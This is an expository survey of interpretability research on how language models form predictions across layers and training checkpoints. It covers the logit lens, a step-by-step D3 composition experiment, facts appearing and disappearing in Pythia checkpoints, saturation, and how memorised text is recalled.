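No published experiment appears to read every layer at every training step while a model overfits a tiny text. Du and colleagues followed accuracy throughout training but describe the layers only for the finished models. Nanda and colleagues followed the rule throughout training, but their model had only one layer.

The closest example in size is the model in *Understanding Transformers Using A Minimal Example* (Timm, 2025). It has two layers, 20 numbers per state and about 10,000 parameters, and was trained on 94 words of text, with sentences such as "lemon tastes sour". After 10,000 steps, it correctly completed a held-out sentence, "i like spicy so i like chili". Timm drew the hidden states as stacks of coloured boxes and found that, after the second layer, the state at the last "like" looked very similar to the embedding of "chili".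 This comparison is an informal version of the logit lens, since the model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. But Timm examined only the finished model, and its low loss on the held-out sentence means it had not clearly overfitted.

The missing experiment would add a few false sentences, such as "lemon tastes juicy", to the training text and show at which step and in which layer "juicy" first overtakes "sour". Saving all 10,000 parameters at each of 10,000 steps would take only about 400 megabytes. Okada and colleagues designed their browser tool for moving through a model's training history, and it accepts a user's own checkpoints.

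## An eight-layer model that computes one step per layer

A two-hop question has one intermediate result, the bridge entity, but a longer calculation has several. A transformer could compute these in order, each in a higher layer than the one before. In a 2026 blog post, a researcher described training small transformers to do this and using the logit lens to check whether they did. Most attempts failed because the models learned other ways to get the right answer.

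### Combining the symmetries of a triangle

The task uses the six movements that leave the outline of an equilateral triangle unchanged. The rotations r0, r1 and r2 turn the triangle by 0, 120 and 240 degrees. The reflection s0 swaps the lower two corners, s1 swaps the top and lower right, and s2 swaps the top and lower left. Doing any two movements in a row has the same effect as one of the six, and together they form a group called D3.

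Corner A starts at the top, B at the lower left and C at the lower right. An anticlockwise r1 moves A to the lower left, B to the lower right and C to the top. Then s0 swaps the lower two, which returns B to its starting place and leaves A and C exchanged. s1 has the same effect, so r1 · s0 = s1. Doing s0 first and r1 second exchanges A and B instead, so s0 · r1 = s2.

The researcher chose D3 because of this dependence on order. An earlier attempt used the task from *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO* (Zhang, Backurs and colleagues, 2022), where a chain of clauses such as "a = +1; b = −a" gives each variable the value 1 or −1. Unlike with D3, a model can find the last value by counting minus signs, without following the chain, and the researcher found that one layer was enough.

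For the sequence r0, r1, s0, s2, s1, r1, a step-by-step method starts with r0 and multiplies in one element at a time. The running products are r0, r1, s1, r2, s0 and finally s2, the answer. Each step needs only a table of 6 × 6 = 36 products. Memorising the answer to every six-element sequence would take a table of $6^6$ = 46,656 entries.

### Two ways of scoring the model

The post compares two models, A and B, each with eight layers, 96-dimensional hidden states and six attention heads. A standard transformer of this size has about 0.9 million parameters. Both models take the elements as input, with an operator token between each adjacent pair and a final marker that prompts the answer.

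Model B used the usual full-sequence loss, which scores the prediction at every position. This includes predictions of the random elements, for which the best possible prediction gives all six elements the same probability. In these experiments, standard transformers trained only this way never learned the step-by-step method. The researcher describes them as memorising the large table.

The researcher first trained Model A with an answer-only loss, which ignores every prediction except the last. Once the model reached 100% accuracy, the researcher switched to the full-sequence loss and trained it until it converged. The proposed explanation is that the answer-only loss helps the model learn the step-by-step method by leaving it free to write intermediate results at the operator positions. Models that had learned the method by the end of the first phase kept it in the second. The full-sequence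 loss is therefore compatible with the method, but models trained from scratch with that loss did not learn it. The researcher suspects they would with much longer training, but didn't test this.

Both models also trained on shorter sequences. The weights for lengths one to six were 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36, so the full-length sequences had about 40% of the total weight. The idea came from *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, which found that the ratio of composed to single facts affects whether a model groks. Without this weighting, standard transformers with answer-only loss learned a partial version of the method on only some runs, and compressed it into the last three layers.

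*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues) shows that training on easy and hard compositions together also lets a transformer learn with a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. Such a model must combine several steps in parallel, so a mixture of lengths doesn't favour step-by-step computation in particular.

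### The staircase

The researcher applied the logit lens after every layer, at each operator and at the final marker, and recorded the probability of the correct running product. Chance is one in six, or 17%.

Attention in each layer reads the other positions' outputs from the layer below. If the product of the first three elements appears at its operator in layer 3, the next position can't use it until layer 4. In a step-by-step model, each running product should therefore become readable at least one layer above the previous one. The readings form a staircase when plotted by position and layer.

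The post appears to number the layers from 0, so the top layer is 7 and the first of six results must exist by layer 2. The table shows the latest possible layer for each result in the example sequence. Because the post counts six results for six elements, the first result in the table is the first element alone.

| Element read | Running product | Latest possible layer | First readable in model A |
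|---|---|---|---|
| r0 | r0 | 2 | 1 |
| r1 | r1 | 3 | 1 (only 26%) |
| s0 | s1 | 4 | 3 |
| s2 | r2 | 5 | 4 |
| s1 | s0 | 6 | 4 |
| r1 | s2 | 7 | 5 |

Model A produces every result by its deadline, but it only roughly computes one step per layer, because in two places consecutive results appear in the same layer. The first case is doubtful, since 26% is barely above chance. In the second, more important case, the fifth result appears in the same layer as the fourth, so the model can't have calculated it from the fourth. The researcher suggests that the model uses a combined table for this step, which could take the third result and the next two elements together. Such a table has 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 entries.

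Model B has no staircase. None of its running products rises above chance before the final position. At that position, the answer starts to emerge in layer 3, the fourth layer counting from 0, which is too early for six successive steps at one per layer.

### Deleting the running products

The model might never use a readable result, so the researcher tested whether it did by replacing hidden states with zeros. In a step-by-step calculation, each running product has a critical layer, after which it is no longer needed. Zeroing the states at the running products' positions above the critical layer left both models at about 100% accuracy. Zeroing the state at the critical layer itself destroyed model A's accuracy but not model B's.

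Model A showed two exceptions. It partly recovered from the deletion at the position labelled t[1], and it seemed to use a different method at t[5]. The fourth result was not an exception, which counts slightly against the combined-table explanation, because deleting that result should have done little harm if the fifth step skipped it. Perhaps the model computes the fifth result both with and without the fourth, or the fifth result is only partly formed in layer 4.

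The test is good evidence that model A needs information from those positions, in roughly the expected order. It is weaker evidence about what the information is, because a zero vector erases everything in the state. A more specific test would replace the state with one from a sequence with a different running product. If the original state holds s1 and the replacement holds r2, the multiplication table determines exactly how the final answer should change. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, use this kind of replacement on transformers trained to combine permutations.

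We can learn less from Model B's resistance to deletion, because its answer is already forming in layer 3. Most of the deletions come too late to affect the answer, however the model reached it.

### Intermediate results and early guesses

In GPT-2, the lens usually shows early predictions of the next token. For example, after "aut" it gave "oreceptor" and "oregressive", which are both candidates for that token.

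The s1 that appears after r0, r1 and s0 is different, because it can't be a guess at the next token or the final answer. The next token is another random element, and the three random elements the model has not yet read make all six answers equally likely, whatever the product so far. If the lens favours s1 much more than chance, the model must have computed the product of the first three elements.

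An early guess and a running product also develop differently with depth. An early guess that is correct should persist to the output. By the end of its training, model A had learned the right distribution for the tokens between elements, which after an operator gives all six elements equal probability. A running product must therefore become readable in the middle layers and then fade. Prediction depth would miss this because it measures only when the prediction settles on its final value.

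### Why the lens works so well here

Every intermediate result in this task is a vocabulary item, so the lens can display it. The experimenter can also calculate the correct intermediate result for each position beforehand, instead of searching the top-ranked tokens for one that seems meaningful. In the modular addition model of Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, the intermediate quantities were angles, which no token represents.

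The shorter training sequences, which carried about 60% of the training weight, probably helped too. The product r1 · s0 is an intermediate result in a long sequence but the answer to a short one, where the loss applies to it directly. The model therefore had to learn to write such products in the coordinates that the unembedding reads. It learned this at the answer marker, not at the operators, but it could reuse the same computation at both.

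If a model held the same running products in other directions, the lens would show about 17% at every operator, and the model could look just like model B even if it worked step by step. The missing staircase is therefore weak evidence that model B computes no intermediate products. The early appearance of its answer is much better evidence that it does not work in six successive steps.

A linear probe could look for products in other directions, and in this task it would be hard for the probe to calculate them itself. A linear classifier scores each possible answer by adding a score for the first element to a score for the second. Both r0 · r0 and s0 · s0 equal r0, while r0 · s0 and s0 · r0 equal s0. The two pairs of products contain the same elements in the same positions, so for any given answer, their scores have the same total. The classifier therefore can't favour r0 for both products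 in the first pair and s0 for both in the second. A probe that recovered every running product would have to use information the model had already combined. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *Sequential Group Composition*, that no linear map can compute these products from separately encoded elements.

Zhang and colleagues trained such probes, one per layer, on the version of their task with values of 1 and −1. They compared BERT, which has different weights in each of its 12 layers, with ALBERT, which uses the same weights in every layer. Probes on deeper layers could decode values further along the chain, and the relationship between depth and position in the chain was closer to linear in ALBERT.

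### Could the models be working in parallel?

D3 rules out simply counting minus signs, but other shortcuts remain. One treats the digits in the elements' names as numbers and adds them up, reversing the sign of any that follow an odd number of reflections. For r0, r1, s0, s2, s1, r1 this gives

$$0+1+0-2+1-1=-1$$

which is 2 after wrapping around at 3. The sequence contains three reflections, an odd number, so the answer is the reflection s2. A model could count the reflections before each element in one round and add the signed numbers in another, without finding any running product. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, prove that shortcuts whose depth doesn't grow with the length of the sequence exist for a broad class of problems, which includes this one.

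A model could also multiply neighbouring pairs and then combine the results in a tree, which takes three rounds for six elements. Model B's answer emerges in its fourth layer, late enough for the tree, the signed sum or a memorised table. The post favours the table, but the readings are consistent with all three. If the lens first splits the probability among the three rotations or the three reflections, that would suggest that model B had counted the reflections first. Testing the model on sequences kept out of training would show how much it had memorised.

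Model A is harder to explain with a purely parallel method. A tree also produces some running products, but it doesn't need all of them. For example, it can get the answer from the product of the first four elements and the product of the last two, without the third or fifth running product. The damage from deleting states at most positions is therefore evidence against a tree. A mixture of single and double steps fits the results best.

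### How far the result generalises

Model A shows that a standard transformer can learn to calculate mostly step by step, and that the logit lens can reveal this. It doesn't show that transformers usually calculate this way, because the researcher needed a particular task, loss and data mixture, and even then success varied with the random seed. The researcher also reports that the results were very sensitive to the choice of task and architecture.

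Li and colleagues studied the same group, described as the rearrangements of three objects. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 elements, with the correct running product as the target at every position. The models learned either a tree-like method or one that first computed whether the result was an odd or even rearrangement. Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step calculation, so scoring the intermediate results is not enough to produce it. But a 12-layer model has too few layers for 100 successive steps, so this result doesn't show which method a model would learn when there are enough layers, as there were for six elements.

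Reusing the same weights in every layer seems to make step-by-step calculation easier to learn. In the D3 experiments, models with shared weights learned it from answer-only loss without the special data weighting, though not from full-sequence loss. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (Redman, Johnson and Robinson, 2026) reports a similar difference between ALBERT, which shares weights across layers, and BERT, on chains that used only the identity and one reflection from D3. ALBERT needed at least four layers to resolve a chain of four variables, while BERT could do it with two if it had enough attention heads. When the 12-layer versions were tested on longer chains than those in training, ALBERT could continue into the extra variables, but BERT's accuracy on them fell to chance.

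## Layer predictions across training checkpoints

The triangle task set the correct intermediate answers in advance, and the logit lens was applied to those models only after training. Ordinary text offers less to check the lens's readings against, and the readings also change between checkpoints. LensLapse, a browser tool by Okada and colleagues, applies the logit lens to 38 checkpoints of Pythia-70M, a six-layer model trained on about 300 billion tokens of varied text. Over a single training run, facts appear in the readings, disappear and sometimes return.

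### How "Tokyo" reaches the top

For "The capital of Japan is the city of", the last layer's distribution at step 16 is close to uniform. The top token has a probability of about 0.0003, compared with 0.00002 for each token in a uniform distribution over 50,000 tokens. By step 64, five common tokens (the comma, "the", the colon, the line break and "and") account for 67% of the top-1 predictions across 16 prompts and every layer. At step 512 their share is 36%, though frequent tokens still dominate the grid for the Japan prompt.

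Training raises the scores of common tokens from the first steps because this lowers the loss on almost any text. This early stage also occurs in models other than Pythia, including some that aren't transformers. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) follows 1,314 checkpoints of three architectures, two of them not transformers, and relates their behaviour to word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity of meaning.

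"Tokyo" first takes the lead at step 8,000, after about 17 billion tokens. These are the top-1 predictions after the prompt's last word:

| Point in the model | Step 8,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | a | such |
| After layer 2 | the | producing |
| After layer 3 | the | business |
| After layer 4 | the | capital |
| After layer 5 | Japan | Tokyo |
| After layer 6 | Tokyo | Tokyo |

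With training, the predictions after layers 4 and 5 improve, but those after layers 1 to 3 arguably get worse. "Of the" is among the most common word pairs in English, so "the" is a sensible guess based only on the last word, "of", but "producing" is not. The lower layers may no longer encode early predictions, or they may encode them in coordinates that the logit lens no longer decodes well. A tuned lens might help distinguish between these explanations, but LensLapse doesn't have one yet.

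Decoding Pythia's embedding directly gives fragments such as "gett". In GPT-2, this would roughly return the input word, but Pythia learns its embedding and unembedding separately, as Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* points out.

After step 8,000, the probability of "Tokyo" reaches a low of 0.030 at step 32,000 and ends at 0.082. "Tokyo" loses the lead for most of the period from step 12,000 to 56,000, and it leads at only 10 of the 38 checkpoints. That count slightly understates how well it does, because some of the other 28 checkpoints come from the first 1,000 steps, when no fact could have led. The fall in probability is still substantial, since the loss on this answer is about 1.0 higher at the low point than at the end of training. Okada and colleagues also plot "the", which peaks in mid-training and then declines, and they interpret the two curves as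 competition between word frequency and the fact.

### Other sizes and other facts

| Model | "Tokyo" first leads | "Paris" first leads | Final probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | step 72,000 | never | 0.0012 |
| Pythia-70M | step 8,000 | never | 0.0028 |
| Pythia-160M | step 32,000 | step 32,000 | 0.022 |

For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", only the largest of the three models ever ranks "Paris" first, and by the end of training it ranks "Paris" third. Pythia-70M also loses correct predictions during training. After "Water is made of hydrogen and", it ranks "oxygen" first at step 8,000 but not at step 143,000, and its ranking of "Washington" changes similarly.

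All three models read the same text in the same order, so the data can't explain why the middle one learned "Tokyo" first. Chance may have played a large part. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between models that differed only in their random seeds. The models first grew more alike and then sharply less so. Larger ones drew together again late in training, but small ones never did. A date from one run of a small model is therefore weak evidence about models of that size. Nine further runs of the small Pythia models are public, and trying the same prompts on them would show which losses repeat. (The dates for the 160M model are also coarser, because LensLapse has only 20 of its checkpoints.)

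The same caution applies to the order in which Pythia-70M learns its answers. The variable name "b" after "return a +" first becomes the top prediction at step 1,000, the words "much" and "time" in everyday phrases at 2,000 and 3,000, "Tokyo" at 8,000 and "Washington" at 32,000. Okada and colleagues describe a progression from syntax to semantics to facts. But there are only a few prompts of each kind, and "time" is a much more common word than "Washington", so word frequency alone might produce this order.

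*Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) uses the method on a larger scale, averaging over many translation prompts in a multilingual model. The model at first copies the source word and only later translates it. At early checkpoints, the lens shows the last layer lowering the probability of the copied word, even in the 4.4% of cases where the copy is the correct translation. Later in training, the drop disappears for those cases. A layer's effect on a prediction can thus change during training even if the final answer stays the same.

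### Skills that peak in the first 2,000 steps

A model that no longer gives a fact in response to one prompt might still give it when the prompt is worded differently. The 11.5-million-parameter story model of Li and Sreedhar is better evidence of real loss, because the same three of eight structural skills peaked and then declined in all five runs. The three skills were sentence endings, adjective order, and continuing after modal verbs, and accuracy on the last fell from 87% to 66%. In most of the word-association tests, however, the model learned the association at a similar time in each run and apparently kept it.

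Li and Sreedhar compared the peak and final checkpoints of two further runs to locate the worst of these losses, which was in ending sentences. Activation patching suggested that the loss arose in the first three layers, where patching recovered 38.3 percentage points of accuracy in one run and 23.3 in the other. The second result is uncertain, at 1.83 standard errors from zero. They then removed attention heads one at a time and found a single critical head in each run, but it was a different head in each.

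Li and Sreedhar hypothesize that these heads did not simply deteriorate, but that training put them to another use at the expense of the skill they once supported. Removing some of them from the final model improved performance on one test and harmed it on another, whereas removing a head that had merely stopped working would have little effect on either. The hypothesis is based on one small model.

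### Why training can undo what it has taught

Training lowers the average loss across predictions, so a model can lose a particular skill if losing it improves other predictions. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* shows this with synthetic data that a model can predict either by using examples in the prompt or by recalling answers from its weights. The model first learns to use the examples, then comes to rely on recall instead, while the training loss keeps falling.

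If recall eventually gives the lower loss, it is unsurprising that the model ends up using it. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) identifies the harder question of why a less accurate general method should emerge first and then fade. It compares training to Bayesian inference, which favours a simple solution that fits tolerably when there is little data, then shifts to a more complex one that fits better as data accumulates. This could describe the story model, but Li and Sreedhar would need to identify what replaced the lost skills to show it.

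Limited capacity could make such trades more common. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained a 6-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per parameter, and then fine-tuned it on new text. The model could not reach a low loss on both the old and the new text. Among models with the same loss before fine-tuning, larger ones forgot less. Pythia-70M was trained on over 4,000 tokens per parameter, so it may also have been short of capacity. However, the experiment involved a switch to new data, whereas Pythia's data mixture stayed the same throughout training.

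Small models are also slower to settle. *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) compares the output of each Pythia layer at a checkpoint with its output at the end of training, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern of similarities between inputs. A fifth of the way through training (around step 29,000), the 2.8B model averaged 0.8 for feed-forward networks and 0.7 for attention, while the 70M and 160M models were at about 0.5. The lower layers settled first at every size. "Tokyo" lost its lead while much of the 70M model was still changing, and since its probability was below 0.1, a small change would have been enough to displace it.

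### Saturation

Some small models get worse at their own training task late in training, which researchers call saturation. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, measured the loss of Pythia checkpoints on 50,000 tokens sampled from the training data. In models of up to 410 million parameters, the loss fell for most of training and then rose. For Pythia-160M, other tests declined too:

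| Test | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage), perplexity | 24.6 | 32.9 |
| LAMBADA, accuracy | 40.3% | 38.0% |
| WikiText, perplexity | 30.5 | 33.4 |
| StoryCloze (story endings), accuracy | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| SciQ (science questions), accuracy | 79.6% | 73.4% |
| ARC-Easy (school science), accuracy | 46.5% | 43.2% |

Perplexity is $e$ to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

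Saturation differs from overfitting to a tiny dataset because it raises the loss on the training data, which contains hundreds of billions of tokens. Raschka's model, which overfit, read the same 4,608 tokens ten times, and its training loss fell as its held-out loss rose.

Godey and colleagues trace the problem to the unembedding. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 but only a few hundred numbers per state can't set every token's logit independently, a limit called the softmax bottleneck. Suppose the states in the three-word example had just one number, $h$, and the unembedding values of *cat*, *dog* and *the* were 1, 0 and −1. The logits would be $h$, 0 and $-h$, so *dog* could never have the single highest logit, whatever the layers computed. In real models, Godey and colleagues restricted the unembedding to fewer independent directions and retrained it. Predictions became noticeably worse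 below about 1,000 directions, regardless of the model's size. Pythia-160M and Pythia-70M are both below that level, with 768 and 512 numbers per state.

They also found that the small models' unembeddings changed abruptly at about the time performance dropped, with a few directions coming to dominate. But the size of the state stays the same throughout training, so it can explain why a small model's loss stops falling but not why it rises.

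Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, tested whether the collapse of the unembedding is that cause. They measured it with the effective rank, which counts how many directions a matrix really uses:

$$R(W)=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big),\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

The singular values $\sigma_k$ are the matrix's strengths along its independent directions. Two equal strengths give an effective rank of 2, while a split of 0.9 to 0.1 gives 1.38. Pythia-14M's effective rank fell sharply as its loss rose. Kulkarni and colleagues then trained a model in the style of OLMo, another open model family. It matched Pythia-14M except that it ran attention and the feed-forward network one after the other instead of in parallel. Neither the loss nor the effective rank of this model deteriorated. A version trained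 on less text in smaller batches ended with a much lower effective rank, but its loss still did not rise.

So low rank alone doesn't cause saturation, and saturation isn't inevitable in small models. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that Pythia's side-by-side layout is the cause, but a single matched pair isn't enough to establish that.

Saturation might have contributed to the loss of "Paris" in Pythia-160M. It doesn't explain the dip in "Tokyo" well, since "Tokyo" recovered, and it can't explain why the story model lost some skills within a few thousand steps.

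### When the unembedding changes instead of the layer

The logit lens follows the same recipe at every checkpoint, but one of its ingredients, the unembedding, is itself still in training. Take the state (0.5, 1.3) from the three-word example, where "dog" leads "cat" by 1.3 to 0.5. If later training moves the vector for "cat" from (1, 0) to (2, 0.5), the same state gives "cat" a logit of 1.65, and the prediction switches although the layer's output is unchanged. In general, write $h$ and $w_v$ for the normalised state and the unembedding vector of token $v$ at one checkpoint, and $h'$ and $w'_v$ for the same quantities at a later one. The token's logit then changes by

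$$h'\cdot w'_v-h\cdot w_v=(h'-h)\cdot w_v+h'\cdot(w'_v-w_v)$$

The first term comes from the change in the state alone, while the second is zero unless the unembedding has changed.

In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) decoded one checkpoint's states with another checkpoint's unembedding to separate the effects of the two. After "The keys to the cabinet", the final state of Pythia-1B at step 1,000 favoured "is" when decoded with its own unembedding and the correct "are" when decoded with the finished model's. Over a set of such prompts, the swap raised accuracy from 80.0% to 92.5%. But when they first rotated the later unembedding to match the earlier one as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%. The gain therefore depended on the later unembedding's overall orientation, not just on how its word vectors lie relative to one another.

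Ordinary next-token prediction gives firmer evidence. Applying the step-1,000 unembedding to Pythia-1B's hidden states lowers the loss by 1.50 for states from step 256 and by 0.15 for states from step 512. Later unembeddings still do better after the same kind of rotation. In Pythia-6.9B at step 512, a linear probe identifies almost perfectly whether the subject is singular or plural, but the model's own unembedding is still at chance on the verb, as is every intermediate unembedding that He and colleagues tried.

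An experiment tested the cause by training 31-million-parameter models that differed only in how fast the unembedding learned. The faster the unembedding learned, the sooner the model's outputs caught up with what a probe could find in the model's states. The final losses differed by at most 0.06. Each setting had one run.

In Pythia, the unembedding reorganises mainly between steps 512 and 1,600. After that, a state is best decoded with the unembedding from its own checkpoint or a neighbouring one. LensLapse's grids for steps 16 to 512 and acquisition dates near step 1,000 are therefore the least reliable. This change is less likely to have distorted the later rise and fall of "Tokyo". In Li and Sreedhar's model, patching states in the first three layers alone recovered much of the lost accuracy, which is also evidence against the unembedding as the main cause.

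He and colleagues swapped unembeddings only at the last layer, so it is unknown how much a swap would change intermediate predictions. LensLapse would make this easy to test, because it stores the lens (final normalisation and unembedding) separately from the rest of each checkpoint.

Conjecture found that the outlier entries in Pythia's residual stream grow quickly early in training, then slowly shrink, and are largest in the middle layers. These outliers distort the logit lens, so its readings can change during training even if the other entries stay the same. Numerical precision also affects the predictions. When Okada and colleagues stored Pythia-70M's weights as 8-bit numbers, 12% of the last layer's top predictions changed at step 8,000 and 48% at step 143,000. They use 16-bit weights, which changed none in their tests.

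### Prediction depth and iteration learned

Prediction depth and iteration learned reduce such histories to two numbers, and both have exact definitions. Let $\hat y_l^{(t)}$ be the top-1 prediction after layer $l$ at training step $t$, in a model with $L$ layers and $T$ steps of training. Then

$$\text{prediction depth}=\min\{l:\hat y_k^{(T)}=\hat y_L^{(T)}\text{ for all }k\ge l\}$$

$$\text{iteration learned}=\min\{t:\hat y_L^{(s)}=\hat y_L^{(T)}\text{ for all }s\ge t\}$$

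Prediction depth therefore depends only on the finished model, while iteration learned depends only on the last layer. For the Japan prompt, Pythia-70M has a prediction depth of 5 with the logit lens. "Tokyo" first became the top prediction at step 8,000 but did not stay on top, so its iteration learned is somewhere after step 32,000.

Neither definition depends on the correct answer, so for the Eiffel Tower prompt in Pythia-160M, both numbers would apply to the incorrect token that ends up ranked first.

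Belrose and colleagues compared iteration learned with prediction depth in Pythia 12B, using 143 checkpoints for the first and the final checkpoint for the second. The table gives the Spearman correlation between them across the examples of each multiple-choice task.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiQA | 0.660 | 0.620 | 76.1% |
| QQP | 0.585 | −0.340 | 0.381 (F1 score) |
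| ARC-Easy | 0.577 | 0.500 | 69.7% |
| SST-2 | 0.555 | 0.292 | 64.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.547 | 0.485 | 32.4% |
| SciQ | 0.530 | 0.505 | 91.9% |
| WinoGrande | 0.517 | 0.537 | 63.9% |
| LogiQA | 0.498 | 0.277 | 21.4% |
| QNLI | 0.409 | −0.099 | 53.0% |
| MNLI | 0.395 | 0.435 | 40.4% |
| RTE | 0.156 | 0.347 | 60.0% |

With the tuned lens, examples whose predictions settle late in training also tend to settle in later layers. All 11 correlations are positive, from 0.156 to 0.660. The choice of lens matters a great deal. On QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation is 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the other lens.

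Belrose and colleagues treat both numbers as measures of an example's difficulty. The LogiQA row fits this view poorly. The model's accuracy on these four-option logic questions is 21.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing, yet the correlation is 0.498. The predictions that settle early on this task are therefore not mainly solutions to easy problems.

Near-ties between options could produce such a correlation even if every example needed the same computation. If the model strongly prefers one option, small changes between layers or checkpoints won't overturn that preference, so both numbers will be low. If two options are nearly tied, the top prediction can keep changing until the last layer and the last checkpoint. Comparing examples with equal final margins would test this explanation.

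Research on human reading suggests that prediction depth is more than a measure of confidence. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) uses ten language models and eight collections of English reading times. It finds that people read a word more slowly when the models resolve it in later layers, even when comparing equally probable words and accounting for the models' uncertainty. It is still unclear whether the extra computation itself slows readers. The paper proposes testing this with experiments that vary the computation a word needs while holding its probability fixed.

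Even then, late settling wouldn't necessarily mean that the model uses more depth for harder problems. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) tested this directly with questions that need a known number of steps and mathematics problems graded by difficulty. It found no sign that later layers contributed more to harder problems, as they should if those problems needed more depth. The test used only 20 examples at each level, so it could have missed a small effect.

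## Memorised and narrowly fine-tuned material in large language models

In the addition model trained on some false sums, the true first digit was often readable after the third layer, and the false digit replaced it only in the last layer. Looking for this pattern in a large language model requires two competing answers, but most text that large models memorise has only one. When a model reproduces a software licence, the memorised continuation is also the correct one. It could overwrite only a prediction based on general knowledge of the language, such as a more common word.

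The two cases also differ during training. A false sum becomes harder to fit as the model learns to add, because the rule for addition gives a different answer. Learning English has the opposite effect on a memorised English passage, since the rules of the language already predict much of it.

### Memorised text in six model families

The broadest comparison comes from Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*. They studied 20 models with 160 million to 32 billion parameters, from the Pythia, OLMo1, OLMo2, OLMo3, OpenLLaMA and StarCoder families. The training data of all six families is public, so they could give each model 32 tokens from its own training text and compare the next 32 tokens it generated with the original. The model always chose its top-1 prediction. If $x_k$ is the generated token and $y_k$ the original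 one, the memorisation score is

$$M=\frac{1}{32}\sum_{k=1}^{32}\mathbf{1}[x_k=y_k]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A sequence counts as memorised if $M=1$ and as unmemorised if $M=0$, meaning that not one of the 32 tokens matched.

With the logit lens, token probabilities in the two groups follow similar curves, rising slowly through the early layers and sharply in the later ones. In those later layers, the probabilities of memorised tokens are often more than 0.5 higher, and these tokens become highly predictable well before the last layer.

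Chen and colleagues conclude that the late jump is mainly a general feature of how models produce output. This fits the smallest GPT-2, where accuracy on ordinary Wikipedia text also rose fastest in the upper layers. In the addition experiment, the evidence for overwriting is therefore that the true digit was readable before the false one. The false digit's late appearance is unremarkable, since most predictions become readable only at the end.

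The gap of 0.5 is less informative than it looks because the definitions partly guarantee it. A memorised token is always the model's top-1 prediction. If the curve for unmemorised text tracks the original token, that token is not the top-1 prediction, so its final probability can't exceed 0.5. If the curve tracks the top-1 prediction instead, the gap shows only that the model gives its top-1 prediction a higher probability on memorised text. The texts also differ in kind. About 74% of the sequences that Pythia-12B memorised came from sources that Chen and colleagues class as structural, such as GitHub code, and code is often easy to predict even when it is new. A better control would be equally predictable text from outside the training data.

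Chen and colleagues propose that memorised recall has two stages: early layers first establish the features and information routing that exact recall needs, and later layers then turn this into output probabilities. The lens provides evidence only for the second stage, because it can miss information that early layers hold in a form the unembedding can't decode.

The case for the early stage rests on two other tests. In one, Chen and colleagues added random noise to the output of the first layer. The attention heads' activations moved away from those of a run without noise, then partly returned in later layers, though less so for memorised sequences. This shows that exact recall is fragile, but it doesn't show that recall happens in the early layers, because noise added to the first layer's output affects every later layer. Testing that would require a comparison with noise added halfway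 through the network.

The other test replaced one attention head at a time with the average of the other heads in its layer. In Pythia-12B and OLMo2-13B, most of the heads that mattered for many kinds of memorised text were in the early-middle layers. This is better evidence for an early stage, but Chen and colleagues measured the damage only on memorised sequences. Replacing an early head might disrupt ordinary text just as much.

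### Memorisation during Pythia's training

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) followed memorised text through the training of six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the same 32-token test but excluded code and repetitive passages. For each model they drew 32 memorised and 32 unmemorised sequences that occur more than five times in the training data, and 32 of each that occur at most five times. They call the frequent memorised sequences "recited" and the rare memorised ones "recollected".

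Their method works with gradients and makes no intermediate predictions. It estimates how much a training update $u$ changes the loss on a sequence:

$$\text{change in loss}=-\lVert\Phi\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\cos(\Phi,u)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the gradient of the sequence's loss, averaged along the path of the update. Its length measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights. The cosine, or alignment, measures how much the update points in a direction that lowers this loss. With a sensitivity of 2 and an update of size 0.1, an alignment of 0.35 lowers the loss by 0.07, and an alignment of 0.18 lowers it by 0.036.

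Those two alignments are close to what Eichin and colleagues found in Pythia-1B when they simulated an update on each sequence itself. Recited sequences had an alignment of 0.3 to 0.4 for most of training, recollected ones about 0.25, and unmemorised ones about 0.18. A single exposure therefore helps the model more on sequences that it ends up memorising.

Eichin and colleagues divide Pythia's 143,000 training steps into three phases:

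| Training steps | What happens |
|---|---|
| Up to about 5,000 | Losses on all four groups fall and then flatten; most memorised tokens become the top-1 prediction |
| About 5,000 to 20,000 | The measured influences settle; it becomes possible to predict which sequences the final model will have memorised |
| After about 20,000 | Training mostly refines and maintains existing memories |

The loss on recited sequences first diverges from the loss on the controls at around step 256, and the loss on recollected sequences does so at around step 1,000. By step 10,000, Pythia-1B correctly predicts more than 80% of the tokens in memorised sequences, almost twice the share in the controls.

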